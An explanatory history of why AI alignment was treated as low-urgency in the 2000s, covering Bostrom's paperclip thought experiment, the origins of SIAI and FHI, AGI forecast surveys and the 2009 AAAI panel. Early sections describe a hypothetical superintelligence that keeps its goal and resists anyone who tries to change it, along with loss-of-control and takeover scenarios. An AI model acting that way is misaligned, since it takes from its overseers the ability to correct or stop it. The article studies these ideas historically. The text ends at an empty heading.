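# Why AI alignment was treated as low-urgency in the mid-2000s, and how that affected funding and attention

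## What was the alignment problem in the 2000s, and who worked on it?

The alignment problem is how to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursue what its designers or users intend. Very few people worked on it in the mid-2000s. Most people who thought about human-level AI, meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, expected it around 2050 or later. Those who worried about its safety were mainly staff at a small American charity and a new institute at Oxford, along with a few academics elsewhere. They did not call it "the alignment problem", a phrase that became common only in the 2010s.

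The difficulty is easiest to see when a machine causes harm by following its goal to the letter, without malfunction or malice. The best-known example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) describes well-meaning programmers who make a mistake in the goal system of a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. The machine's top goal ends up being to make paperclips. It converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and it resists anyone who tries to change the goal.

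Obvious fixes achieve little. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023), a history of the field, considers telling the machine to make a million paperclips and then shut down. The machine can never be certain that it has counted correctly, and each recount slightly raises the probability that it has met its target, so it has a reason to turn the planet into a paperclip-counting apparatus. Programmers could patch that too, but nobody much cares about making paperclips, and goals such as curing cancer or ending hunger leave far more room for a disastrous literal reading.

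Bostrom also argued that a machine would keep whatever top goal it started with. A machine whose top goal is X would evaluate a switch to goal Y by its effect on X. Since switching would make X less likely, the machine would keep its original goal. Bostrom meant this as reassurance, because a machine with a friendly top goal would stay friendly. But the argument applies equally to a machine with the wrong goal, which is why he put so much weight on the initial choice.

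The basic ideas were already decades old. The mathematician Norbert Wiener published an early warning in 1960, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that machines able to design better machines would produce an "intelligence explosion", and that people would remain in charge only if the first such machine were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay brought Good's argument to a wider public and raised the possibility of human extinction.

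### Friendly AI and machine ethics

Two names were in use in the 2000s, and they covered rather different work.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, used the term "Friendly AI" for an AI whose actions would on the whole benefit humanity, even after it had rewritten its own program and become far more capable than its makers. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) set out to describe the design features and cognitive architecture that would produce a benevolent AI.

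Mitchell Waldrop introduced the older phrase, "machine ethics", in a 1987 article for *AI Magazine*. It became the name of a small academic field only in the autumn of 2005, when AAAI, the main American scientific society for AI research, held a symposium on it. AAAI described the subject as the behaviour of machines towards human users and other machines. These were mostly machines that existed or might soon exist, such as household robots, self-driving vehicles and programs that advise people on ethical choices. The symposium's papers included one on a mobile robot based on utilitarianism and one on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics (AAAI, 2005).

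Machine ethicists asked which act was right and how a computer could work it out, while Yudkowsky and Bostrom asked what happens when a very powerful system pursues a slightly wrong answer and nobody can correct it. A typical proposal in machine ethics turned a simple form of utilitarianism into an algorithm. For each action open to the machine, and for each person affected, the program multiplies the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure (on a scale from 2 down to −2) by its duration and its probability. It then adds up the results for everyone and picks the action with the highest total. This is harmless and perhaps useful in a program that ranks a few options typed in by a person. But if the same sum is the top goal of a machine that finds its own options and can act on them, the machine could fail as in the paperclip story, because the highest total may belong to an outcome that nobody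 wanted.

A few people tried to put the second question to the first group. Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, submitted *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard 2005) to the 2005 symposium, calling for a broad political movement to regulate the motives of intelligent machines. The organisers rejected the paper and offered him a poster and a short abstract instead. In a public reply, *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, he complained that every paper on how to implement machine ethics relied on logic, except one that used neural networks. He argued that a machine that learns from rewards builds its own model of the world, and that this model is liable to override ethical rules written in logic, so the ethics has to go into the rewards themselves. He also knew of a second rejected paper on the social consequences of intelligent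 machines, by "a well-known writer on AI ethics" whom he did not name. Hibbard had a grievance, and his account covers only one meeting, but it suggests that a researcher in 2005 could work on machine ethics, in good standing, without ever taking up the danger that worried Bostrom.

### The AI of about 2005

The AI systems of the time showed little sign of that danger. They were narrow, meaning each did one job. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, played only chess, and Bostrom used it in his 2003 paper as an example of something that is not a superintelligence. In 2005 a driverless car completed a 132-mile desert course set by the Pentagon's research agency, but its software was useful only for driving.

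Engineers built much of such a system by hand. To get a program to recognise a face or a pedestrian, they decided which features of an image mattered (edges, corners, patterns of light and dark) and wrote code to extract them. Often only the last stage, which sorted the features into categories, learned from examples. As a result, perception was weak, and telling a cat from a dog in an ordinary photograph was still a hard research problem.

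Neural networks, which are loosely modelled on the brain and can learn such features for themselves, had existed for decades, but most AI researchers had turned to other methods. Burden dates their revival to 2012, when advances in hardware allowed researchers to train large networks with many layers. Until about that time, the computing power used to train leading systems had doubled roughly every two years, so someone looking at the field in 2005 had seen only this slower growth. Afterwards the doubling time fell to months.

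AI had also been through two "AI winters", one in the 1970s and another starting in the late 1980s, when funding and confidence collapsed after promises were not met. A fifty-year-old professor in 2005 had worked through at least one of them. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history of the Oxford institute where he was a researcher, Anders Sandberg (2024) recalls that most mainstream thinkers at the time did not see AI as progressing very fast, and that his colleagues were somewhat unusual in thinking it might transform the world in the not-too-distant future.

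No system at the time was general or capable enough to go wrong in the way Bostrom described. Alignment researchers therefore could not build one, watch it fail and try a remedy, so they had to reason about a machine whose design nobody knew.

### SIAI and FHI

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Vinge had popularized the term "Singularity" for the moment when machines overtake human intelligence and progress becomes too fast for people to follow. The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, and now says its original goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The founders assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality, which would mean that there was no alignment problem to solve and that it was better to build such a machine sooner.

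SIAI's own writing from the time is a little more mixed than this recollection, and shows that friendliness was on the agenda early, alongside speed. SIAI stated its purpose on its American tax form as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and kept that wording until 2006, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In an early notice, the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky wrote that the charity's long-term purpose was to "directly implement" the Singularity, and that it was beginning to press the case for Friendly AI on other AI projects.

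Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, wrote that in 2001 he had noticed the problem of Friendly AI without believing, on a gut level, that it could end in failure. That changed in late 2002, when he reviewed his 1997 AI proposals and worked out what would have happened if anyone had carried them out. He decided that he had to stop and admit that he did not yet know how to build such an AI safely. By his account, admitting this lowered his standing among people trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a near-synonym of human-level AI). They respected working code or, failing that, a readiness to write some as soon as funding arrived, and they had no recognised role for someone still working out what to build.

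MIRI, the organisation now most closely associated with AI risk, spent at least its first two years, as SIAI, trying to bring about advanced AI. Accounts differ slightly on when it changed course. MIRI dates the realisation that prompted the change to 2000–2003 and says that most of its research then moved to alignment, whereas Burden finds it unclear exactly when SIAI gave up trying to create or hasten advanced AI. SIAI did not change the purpose on its tax form until 2007. Most likely, Yudkowsky changed his mind by the end of 2002 and the organisation followed over the next several years.

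Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, at first for three years. The money came from James Martin, a writer on computing who had become a philanthropist. According to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Martin gave the university over £70 million that year, and FHI received a small portion of it. FHI was not an AI safety institute in its early years. Sandberg recalls three salaried researchers besides the director, and a first major project, with European Union money, on the ethics of human enhancement. Its members talked about the risk from AI and counted it among those that concerned them most, but it was not yet a core part of their academic research. That began to change in 2009, when Bostrom started a book on threats to human survival and found the chapter on AI getting out of hand. FHI hired its first technical AI safety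 researchers in 2011 and 2012. (Sandberg is not wholly consistent here. Elsewhere in the same history he calls AI a major focus "since the earliest days", though at first mostly as something that might amplify human abilities.)

Individuals outside these two bodies also raised the issue, including Hibbard and the American legal scholar Richard Posner, who discussed the risks of general AI at some length in a 2004 book on catastrophes. They did not form a movement, and not everyone who was concerned about the danger wanted to slow AI development. Bostrom argued in 2003 that if superintelligence was feasible, someone would probably build it eventually, and that it could then help people survive other dangers, such as weapons based on advanced nanotechnology. The overall risk seemed lowest to him if people built it as soon as possible, with great care.

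### What "low-urgency" meant

A person could grant everything in the paperclip story and still see no reason to hurry. That is a different position from the early SIAI belief that a clever enough machine would be good of its own accord, which denies the problem altogether. To call alignment important but not urgent is to rely on one or more of three claims:

- The distance claim: human-level AI is far off.
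- The lead-time claim: the work needs little lead time, so that people can leave it until human-level AI is near. Lead time here means the years of work needed before a solution is ready.
- The not-yet claim: nobody can usefully start, because too little is known about what the machine will look like.

A distant arrival date for human-level AI justifies delaying alignment work only when combined with some view, stated or not, about how long the work will take. If human-level AI arrives in year A and the work takes L years, the latest safe starting date is A − L. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it arrives in 2050. Work that takes ten years could wait until 2040, but work that takes forty-five years would have to start by 2005.

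In 2003 Bostrom acknowledged that superintelligence might take much longer than a few decades, but he saw no good reason to think the probability of its arriving within the lifetime of some people then alive was negligible. He thought the consequences were large enough to deserve serious attention even if the chance of an early arrival was small. Because the date was uncertain, someone could accept as a best guess that superintelligence was far off and still reject the conclusion that work should wait.

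Unlike the other claims, the not-yet claim can support waiting however close the danger is, because if useful work cannot begin before some year S, money spent earlier is wasted. But the work will then finish in time only if S + L is no later than A, which is not guaranteed. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, raised this problem in 2008 in a comment beneath *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He understood Yudkowsky's plan as solving Friendliness before building a powerful AGI. Legg wrote that anyone who worked on Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also expected that solving it would take longer than building the first powerful AGI.

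Legg was arguing about who would finish first, and another commenter replied that there is no point in arriving sooner at a bad outcome. In making that argument, Legg accepted much of the not-yet claim but rejected the lead-time claim. If both judgements are right, a distant forecast is little reassurance. Safety work that has to wait for a concrete design, and then takes longer than turning that design into a working machine, will be late whether the machine arrives in 2030 or in 2080.

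## When did people in the 2000s expect human-level AI?

The claim that human-level AI was far off rested on forecasts, and there were few of them in the mid-2000s. Two polls from 2005 and 2006 put the date well after 2050. Later polls drew more heavily on people with a special interest in the subject, and most of their median estimates fell between 2040 and 2050. The 2050 figure comes from polls that Oxford researchers ran in 2011 and 2012–13, so it reflects opinion in the early 2010s.

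The table below gives the main polls. *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), compiled by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, preserves the wording of the earlier ones. Müller and Bostrom (2016) obtained the 2006 vote counts from the organisers and printed them in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Where a row has three dates, they are the median answers for a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of human-level AI. Half of the respondents gave a date earlier than the median and half gave a later one.

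| Date | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Bainbridge: 26 contributors to reports on "converging technologies" | When the knowledge and computing power will exist for machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain" | Median 2085 |
| July 2006 | AI@50 conference: 123 votes | The earliest date at which machines could "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence" | 41% "more than 50 years", 41% "never" |
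| August 2007 | Bruce Klein's online survey: 888 answers | "When will AI surpass human-level intelligence?" | Median between 2030 and 2050 |
| March 2009 | AGI-09 conference: 21 participants | When AI will pass the Turing test (one of four milestones) | 2020 / 2040 / 2075 |
| January 2011 | FHI conference: 35 participants | By what year they would assign each chance to "human-level machine intelligence", if no global catastrophe halts progress | 2028 / 2050 / 2150 |
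| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom: 170 people in four groups | By what year a machine could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" | 2022 / 2040 / 2075 |

### The polls of 2005 to 2009

The AI@50 poll is the closest measure of what ordinary AI researchers thought in the middle of the decade. The conference was held at Dartmouth College, fifty years after the summer project there that launched AI as a field. Of the 123 votes, fifty went to "more than 50 years" and another fifty to "never". The other 23, or 19%, were for dates within the next fifty years.

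The veterans of the 1956 project disagreed just as widely. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought human-level AI was likely but not assured by 2056. Oliver Selfridge thought computers would not reach it by then, while Ray Solomonoff expected really smart machines soon.

The vote should be interpreted with caution. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* cites Luke Muehlhauser, who ran SIAI and then MIRI in the early 2010s, as warning that many of the voters were probably students. That is plausible, because the Pentagon's research agency had sponsored several dozen graduate and postdoctoral students to attend, who had training in the field but were not its leaders. Muehlhauser also suspected that some people thought the question was partly about whether machines could be conscious.

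The wording seems to have mattered. On the same day, the organisers also asked when people would understand the basic operations of the human brain well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. Of the 89 people who voted, about half (44) chose a date within fifty years, and 21% chose "never", half the share on the main question. Some of the gap is reasonable, since people would have to understand the brain before they could build anything with that knowledge. But the main question's phrase "every other aspect of human intelligence" also set a very demanding standard. Someone who expected machines to outdo human scientists but never to feel embarrassment could honestly have voted "never", even though Bostrom was worried about exactly that kind of machine.

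Bainbridge's poll had the latest median date of all, but few of its respondents worked on AI in particular. AI Impacts describes them as mostly experts from government, national laboratories, universities and companies, working on nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science.

Klein's survey leans the other way. Klein was a futurist with a keen interest in AGI, and according to AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey*, the 888 answers came from "friends" of an unspecified kind. About half of them named a date before 2050. It is by far the largest of these polls, but its size does not help much because the respondents were one enthusiast's acquaintances.

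The AGI-09 respondents were enthusiasts too, though better informed. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) surveyed 21 people at the conference, which was for researchers trying to build general AI directly. Eleven were academics, including six doctoral students, and 17 of the 21 said they were actively doing AI research. People who choose such a project are likely to be hopeful about it, and most people underestimate how long their own projects will take. But the respondents had thought far more than the average computer scientist about when human-level AI might arrive.

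Their median dates for a 50% chance were 2030 for solving problems as well as a third-grader (about age nine), 2040 for passing the Turing test and 2045 for scientific work worthy of a Nobel Prize. They disagreed on the order. One thought Nobel-level science would come before the Turing test, because a machine has to hide its superior abilities to pass for human.

The meaning of the 2040 date is also uncertain. The Turing test requires a machine to pass for a human in conversation. Some respondents asked how long the conversation should last, and the organisers told them to think of an hour rather than five minutes, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*. An hour of convincing conversation requires much less than the full range of human intellectual work, so "human-level AI by 2040" is a loose summary of the respondents' forecasts.

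The survey also asked respondents to imagine $100 billion a year of extra funding for AGI research, though a typing error made this $1 billion on some forms. Their forecasts moved by only a few years. Many thought that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people, and several thought so much money would slow the research down. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the peer-reviewed version of the survey, reported strong disagreement about timing but concluded that people should seriously consider the possibility of human-level AI in the near term.

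### How a median of 2050 can include a one-in-ten chance by 2028

The dates 2028, 2050 and 2150 come from FHI's poll, reported in *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011). Sandberg and Bostrom collected 35 forms at FHI's machine intelligence conference on 16 January 2011, a response rate of about 41%. They defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that could substitute for people in "virtually all cognitive tasks", including those requiring scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. Eight respondents worked in AI and robotics, eight in other areas of computing and engineering, and six in philosophy.

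Two of the 35 implied that such a machine was impossible, and three put the chance of its ever arriving somewhere between 50% and 90%. The dates from the rest were spread like this:

| Chance of human-level machine intelligence | Earliest answer | First quartile | Median | Third quartile | Latest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2015 | 2020 | 2028 | 2030 | 2080 |
| 50% | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2080 | 3050 |
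| 90% | 2050 | 2100 | 2150 | 2250 | 10,000 |

A quarter of the answers fall at or before the first quartile, and three quarters at or before the third.

The typical respondent thought there was an even chance of human-level AI by 2050. People often shorten this to "experts expected AI in 2050", which makes the date sound more certain than it was. The typical respondent also saw a one-in-ten chance by 2028, only seventeen years after the poll. Three quarters of those who gave dates for the 10% chance put it at 2030 or earlier.

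Suppose that the three medians belonged to one person. That person would put 10% of the probability on the seventeen years to 2028, another 40% on the twenty-two years from then to 2050, and 40% more on the whole century after that. Per year, this works out at roughly 0.6 percentage points in the first period, 1.8 in the second and 0.4 in the third. So the most dangerous stretch would begin in the late 2020s, and 2050 would mark its end. (The person is a fiction, since each median comes from a separate list of answers. But the quartiles suggest that many respondents held views of this general shape.)

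Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a large grain of salt". The participants were few and self-selected, and some belonged to visiting groups whose members presumably shared opinions. The poll also included a small test of foresight, asking how likely IBM's Watson computer was to beat the human champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* a month later. The median answer was 64.5%, and Watson won. Since the participants were only mildly confident about an event a month away, their predictions about events decades away were unlikely to be precise.

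Respondents who gave a later date for a 10% chance of human-level AI were also more likely to expect its consequences to be neutral. The correlation was strong, at 0.8, and was one of only three that remained significant after a correction for testing many pairs of variables. But the sample had only 35 people, so the evidence is weak, and it cannot show whether expecting a later date made people less worried or the reverse.

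### The larger survey of 2012–13

The philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom tried to survey more than just enthusiasts. They invited about 550 people from four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in AGI conferences, members of the Greek professional association for AI, and the hundred most-cited living authors in the field. They avoided the phrase "human-level" because it irritated some researchers, and asked about a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person.

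The overall median for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040. That figure is weighted toward the AGI conferences, which supplied 72 of the 170 responses and also had a median of 2040. The other medians were 2048 for the philosophy conference and 2050 for both the Greek association and the most-cited authors.

The most-cited authors matter most here because they are the closest we have to a sample of the field's establishment. Their three dates were 2024, 2050 and 2070. AI Impacts' compilation mistakenly gives the combined figures for all four groups, 2022, 2040 and 2075, which makes leading researchers' middle date look ten years earlier than it was. Only 29 of the hundred replied, and people who find the question silly are presumably less likely to answer it. In the Greek association, the response rate was 10%.

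The mean date for a 50% chance was 2081, later than the median, because a few answers far in the future raised the mean and no answer could lie in the past to balance them. Müller and Bostrom excluded anyone who ticked "never" from both the mean and the median. Seven people did so for the 50% chance and 28 for the 90% chance.

The survey also asked how such machines would affect humanity in the long run if they came to exist. Respondents gave an average probability of 18% to an outcome that was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The most-cited authors who replied gave it 8% on average, and typically saw a one-in-ten chance that such machines would exist by 2024. Respondents reported a serious risk even though their median date for such machines was distant.

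The polls cannot settle whether AI researchers had become more optimistic since 2006. Four fifths of the AI@50 voters said human-level AI was more than fifty years away or would never come. Six or seven years later, half of the most-cited authors who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey gave at least even odds of human-level AI by 2050. But the polls had different respondents and questions. The AI@50 question covered every aspect of intelligence, while Müller and Bostrom asked about professional competence and let respondents give dates for three different probabilities.

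A different method of asking can move the estimated date even further. Starting around 2012, the economist Robin Hanson informally asked about ten AI experts how far their own subfields had come towards human ability in the previous twenty years. Most said 10% or less. At that pace, reaching human ability would take well over another century, and AI Impacts reads the answers as implying more than 200 years in most fields. Hanson's experts were broadly similar to Müller and Bostrom's most-cited authors, but he asked them about past progress instead of a future date.

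### Kurzweil, Legg and Yudkowsky

Some individuals gave much earlier dates. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045. He defended a similar date at AI@50, where many participants disagreed with him. Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, and he kept to that range in *The Technological Singularity* (2010). As of October 2026, the final date in each of these forecasts is still in the future.

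In 2009, Shane Legg gave a probability distribution for when AGI would arrive. According to Aigazine's *AGI probability forecast from 2009 points to 2028 timeline*, his most likely year was about 2025 and his expected date was about 2028. The expected date was later because the distribution had a long tail of later dates, which raises the average without moving the peak. His view has barely changed since, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He defines "minimal AGI" as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, and he expects AI to reach the full range of human cognition three to six years after minimal AGI.

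Yudkowsky's early dates turned out to be wrong. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) set 2010 as the target for completing a self-improving AI, and thought 2005 would be better. This was partly a statement of intent, since he called the document a description of how to change the future, not a projection of it. But by his own account, his real guess for the Singularity at around that time was similar, at 2008 to 2015.

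*On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) lists several of Yudkowsky's predictions that turned out wrong or overconfident, including that his team could build AGI before 2010 and that nanotechnology would soon cause human extinction. Garfinkel described the examples as cherry-picked, so they are not a fair sample of Yudkowsky's predictions. Yudkowsky has asked readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.

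Peter Voss, who ran an AI company, was also too early. He reportedly estimated in 2009 that human-level AI was about eight years away. So some of the people who felt the most urgency in the 2000s were relying on forecasts that turned out to be wrong, and a professor who thought it absurd to expect human-level AI by 2010 was right about the date.

This does not refute the case for concern, because the more careful versions of it did not depend on an early date. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) claimed only "a substantial chance" of human-level AI before 2100, which is compatible with every median in the table of polls. Bostrom's 2003 argument required only a non-negligible chance that it would arrive within the lifetime of someone then living.

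### Where the figure 2050 comes from

The date of about 2050 comes from forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. The polls did not cover how long safety work would take, and no one in the 2000s is known to have argued in writing that alignment work could wait until then.

*The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's reply to Kurzweil, is the closest a sceptic of the period came to saying when work on AI safety should begin. Aaronson accepted that people might have built superintelligent AI "a century hence", but he thought this less likely than commonly supposed and, in any case, no reason to neglect war, poverty, disease and climate change. His argument was about present priorities, and he named no year for safety work to start.

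In informal discussions, people connected AGI forecasts with the urgency of alignment work. In an online discussion soon after Legg published his forecast, one participant agreed that if AGI was fifteen years away, people should be amassing resources for Friendly AI research, but thought there was only about a 5% chance that mainstream scientists had overlooked a large probability of superhuman AI within that time. Another replied that even with a median of 2050, the chance of an early arrival was large enough to make the matter urgent. They disagreed over whether to judge urgency by the median date or by the chance of an early arrival.

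People chose 2050 partly because they round. Sandberg and Bostrom noticed that their respondents typically answered in whole decades, and 2050 is the roundest date between the near future and the end of the century. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, for example, gave a 10% chance that AI could do about 80% of jobs at least as well as people by 2030, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2100.

Grace (2015), in *A summary of AI surveys*, found that nearly all the surveys that asked for probabilities gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by a date in the 2020s and a 50% chance by a date between 2040 and 2050. She took this agreement mostly as evidence that respondents "talk to each other and hear about similar famous predictions". She thought it was also some evidence of accuracy, because wildly different results would have meant that most of the surveys were wrong. The surveys also shared some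 organizers and participants. Bostrom helped run both of the Oxford surveys, and the AGI conferences supplied respondents in 2009 and 2012. Agreement among these surveys is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among independent ones would be.

A much older poll suggests that caution about dates was not new. In 1972, more than thirty years before AI@50, the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at adult human level. The median answer was fifty years, or 2022. Müller and Bostrom remark that people tend to predict AI about twenty-five years ahead whenever they are asked, but the median in Michie's poll was twice that. Of those who answered a question about the risk that machines would eventually take over human affairs, about half called it "negligible" and most of the rest called it "substantial".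 Many computer scientists therefore took the risk seriously while expecting human-level AI only in the next century.

### The forecasts of 2026

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) also gives 2050 as the median date for AGI among its panel of experts. The median among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, was 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the experts' median estimate of the chance that most of the panel would agree it had done so was 80%. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would therefore put only about 40% on AGI by 2050.

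The 2026 panel's definition is also much stricter than the older ones. AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, whereas Müller and Bostrom asked about AI that could match a typical human in most professions. FHI's 2011 respondents were looking thirty-nine years ahead when they named 2050, while the 2026 panel was looking twenty-four years ahead.

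The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, gives much earlier dates. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, gives two individual medians, mid-2028 and mid-2030, for an "automated coder", a system that could take over all the programming at a leading AI company. This is a different milestone from the institute's AGI. A person could consistently expect an automated coder by 2030 and AGI only in 2050, but they would have to believe that automating the programmers would not speed up the rest of AI research much.

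## Why did AI researchers see no need to hurry?

AI researchers in the 2000s saw no need to hurry partly because they expected human-level AI to be far off, but most of their other reasons didn't depend on when it would arrive. Many doubted that an intelligence explosion would ever happen. They also had no design for a human-level machine that they could try to make safe, they distrusted the people raising the alarm, and they saw more immediate problems that seemed to deserve their time.

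The best record of what AI researchers thought comes from a panel that AAAI set up in 2008. That is a little late to be direct evidence about 2005, but nobody seems to have asked a group of leading researchers to study the question before then.

### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and AAAI's president at the time, convened the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. Its 25 members were prominent AI researchers, including Tom Mitchell, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon; Andrew Ng of Stanford; and Sebastian Thrun, whose team built the driverless car that won the Pentagon's desert race in 2005. None of them came from SIAI or FHI. Wallach and Allen (2009), in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, remarked that nobody from machine ethics took part either.

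The members knew of the danger because AAAI had asked them to respond to concerns that people might lose control of intelligent machines. It also pointed them to the writings of Good and Vinge and asked what anyone could usefully do in advance.

They worked in three groups. David McAllester, of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, led the group on the pace of AI and the control of intelligent machines. Milind Tambe led the group on disruptive advances, and David Waltz led the group on ethics and law. After several months of discussion by email and telephone, 19 of the 25 met at Asilomar, California, on 21–22 February 2009. Eight members presented highlights at a large AI conference that July, according to IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). The chairs published an interim report in August, but no final report seems to have followed.

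That interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. McAllester's group suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It also wanted to turn attention to shorter-term problems that people could act on.

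The chairs did not give the explanation that the group wanted to share. They offered no argument that an intelligence explosion was unlikely and no date for human-level AI, although AAAI had originally asked Tambe's group to consider the "nature and timing" of disruptive advances. The panel's reasons therefore have to be pieced together from passing remarks in the report, interviews with members and other researchers' writing.

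McAllester's group also called for what would now count as safety research. Its members agreed that more work on "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems" would be valuable, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Verifying a system means establishing in advance, by proof or systematic testing, that it will stay within stated limits. For example, an engineer might try to prove that a robot arm can never exceed a certain speed while a person is within reach. Some members also wanted technical work to define "intelligence explosion" properly, distinguish its possible forms, and find out how likely and risky each was.

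So the panel thought that loss of control was unlikely but that some research relevant to it was worth doing anyway. Five years later, Horvitz (2014), in *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, explicitly connected advances in verifying the behaviour of autonomous systems to the fear of losing control of them. But verification addresses only part of the alignment problem, because it checks a machine against a specification that somebody has to write. Bostrom's paperclip machine would pass such a check, since it does exactly what its goal requires.

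The choice of Asilomar was partly symbolic. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and scientists had halted some experiments beforehand. Horvitz and Selman wrote that the biologists had urgently needed to deal with fast developments, whereas AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress". The only urgency they mentioned about AI was "a perception of urgency by non-experts".

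In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides, Selman later wrote that the panel generally felt the field's development required careful study but that there was "no high urgency for immediate action". The slides are undated but almost certainly come from January 2015. They describe a change of mood "5 years later", and the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies, listed Selman as a participant in its Puerto Rico conference that month and later put the conference slides online. Selman was therefore recalling the panel's mood about six years afterwards and contrasting it with a newer, more worried one. His summary can still be trusted, because the comparison with 1975 in the interim report makes the same point.

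### Disagreement on and around the panel

McAllester did not share the view that his own group wanted to publicise. *The Singularity* (2009), a post on the blog *Computational Complexity*, describes a conversation with him in July 2009. He would not commit to a date, but said that computers would definitely outthink people eventually and might do so in the next couple of decades. He expected that people would first be able to converse easily with computers. Later, he expected an "AI chain reaction", in which a computer improves itself and the improved version does the same.

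Someone later emailed McAllester to ask whether the panel had made progress in sharing its rationale. He replied that many people had supported the report's wording, but that he personally thought nobody should dismiss the possibility of an AI chain reaction in the next few decades. He added, "I am trying my very hardest to make it happen." McAllester had rejected both the distance claim and the scepticism about an intelligence explosion. Researchers who expected AI soon did not necessarily worry about safety, and the same had been true at SIAI in 2000.

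In a radio interview, probably one that NPR broadcast in January 2011, Horvitz doubted that a virtual receptionist of the kind he was building could ever lead to something that takes over the world. He compared this to expecting a kite to evolve into a Boeing 747 on its own. But when the interviewer asked whether he therefore found the singularity ridiculous, he said he didn't, and that he had "mixed feelings".

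In 2014 Horvitz arranged for Stanford University to host a successor to the panel, with a new study every five years for a century. Loss of control was one of the 18 topics he proposed. He wanted researchers to study whether it was possible and what might prevent it, and he thought anxieties about it needed attention "even if they are unwarranted". The timetable suggests that he considered the subject important but not pressing.

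By 2015, panel members were describing the 2009 findings more mildly. Barbara Grosz's slides from a conference that year, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, mention differences of opinion within the field about loss of control, and Horvitz's slides of the same title (2016) report "differences" over superintelligence. McAllester's case shows that the differences were real, but the "overall skepticism" that the chairs reported at the time is a better guide to what most members thought. Both sets of slides also list a possible jump in machine-learning ability among the panel's findings, a warning that does not appear in the interim report. Members may have discussed the possibility and the chairs left it out, or the later accounts may reflect hindsight, since neural networks had taken off in between.

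In 2012, the book *Singularity Hypotheses* reprinted Horvitz and Selman's interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, with comments by two outsiders. One was Vinge, whose 1993 essay had done much to spread the fears that the panel wanted to calm. He agreed with Horvitz and Selman that better tools for collaboration between people and machines were important, and he considered them the most important measure for a good outcome. He also argued that the singularity was unlike climate change because nobody needed to "cry in the wilderness for help"; more and more people would join the effort over time, mostly for happy reasons.

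Vinge's argument would justify patience at any date, as long as the people drawn in by the happy possibilities also worked on the unhappy ones. However, the other commenter, the machine-learning researcher Itamar Arel, thought the breakthrough that AI lacked might come in the not so distant future. He thought people should consider the implications now, and that dismissing them might be a historic mistake.

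### Slow progress and the memory of AI winters

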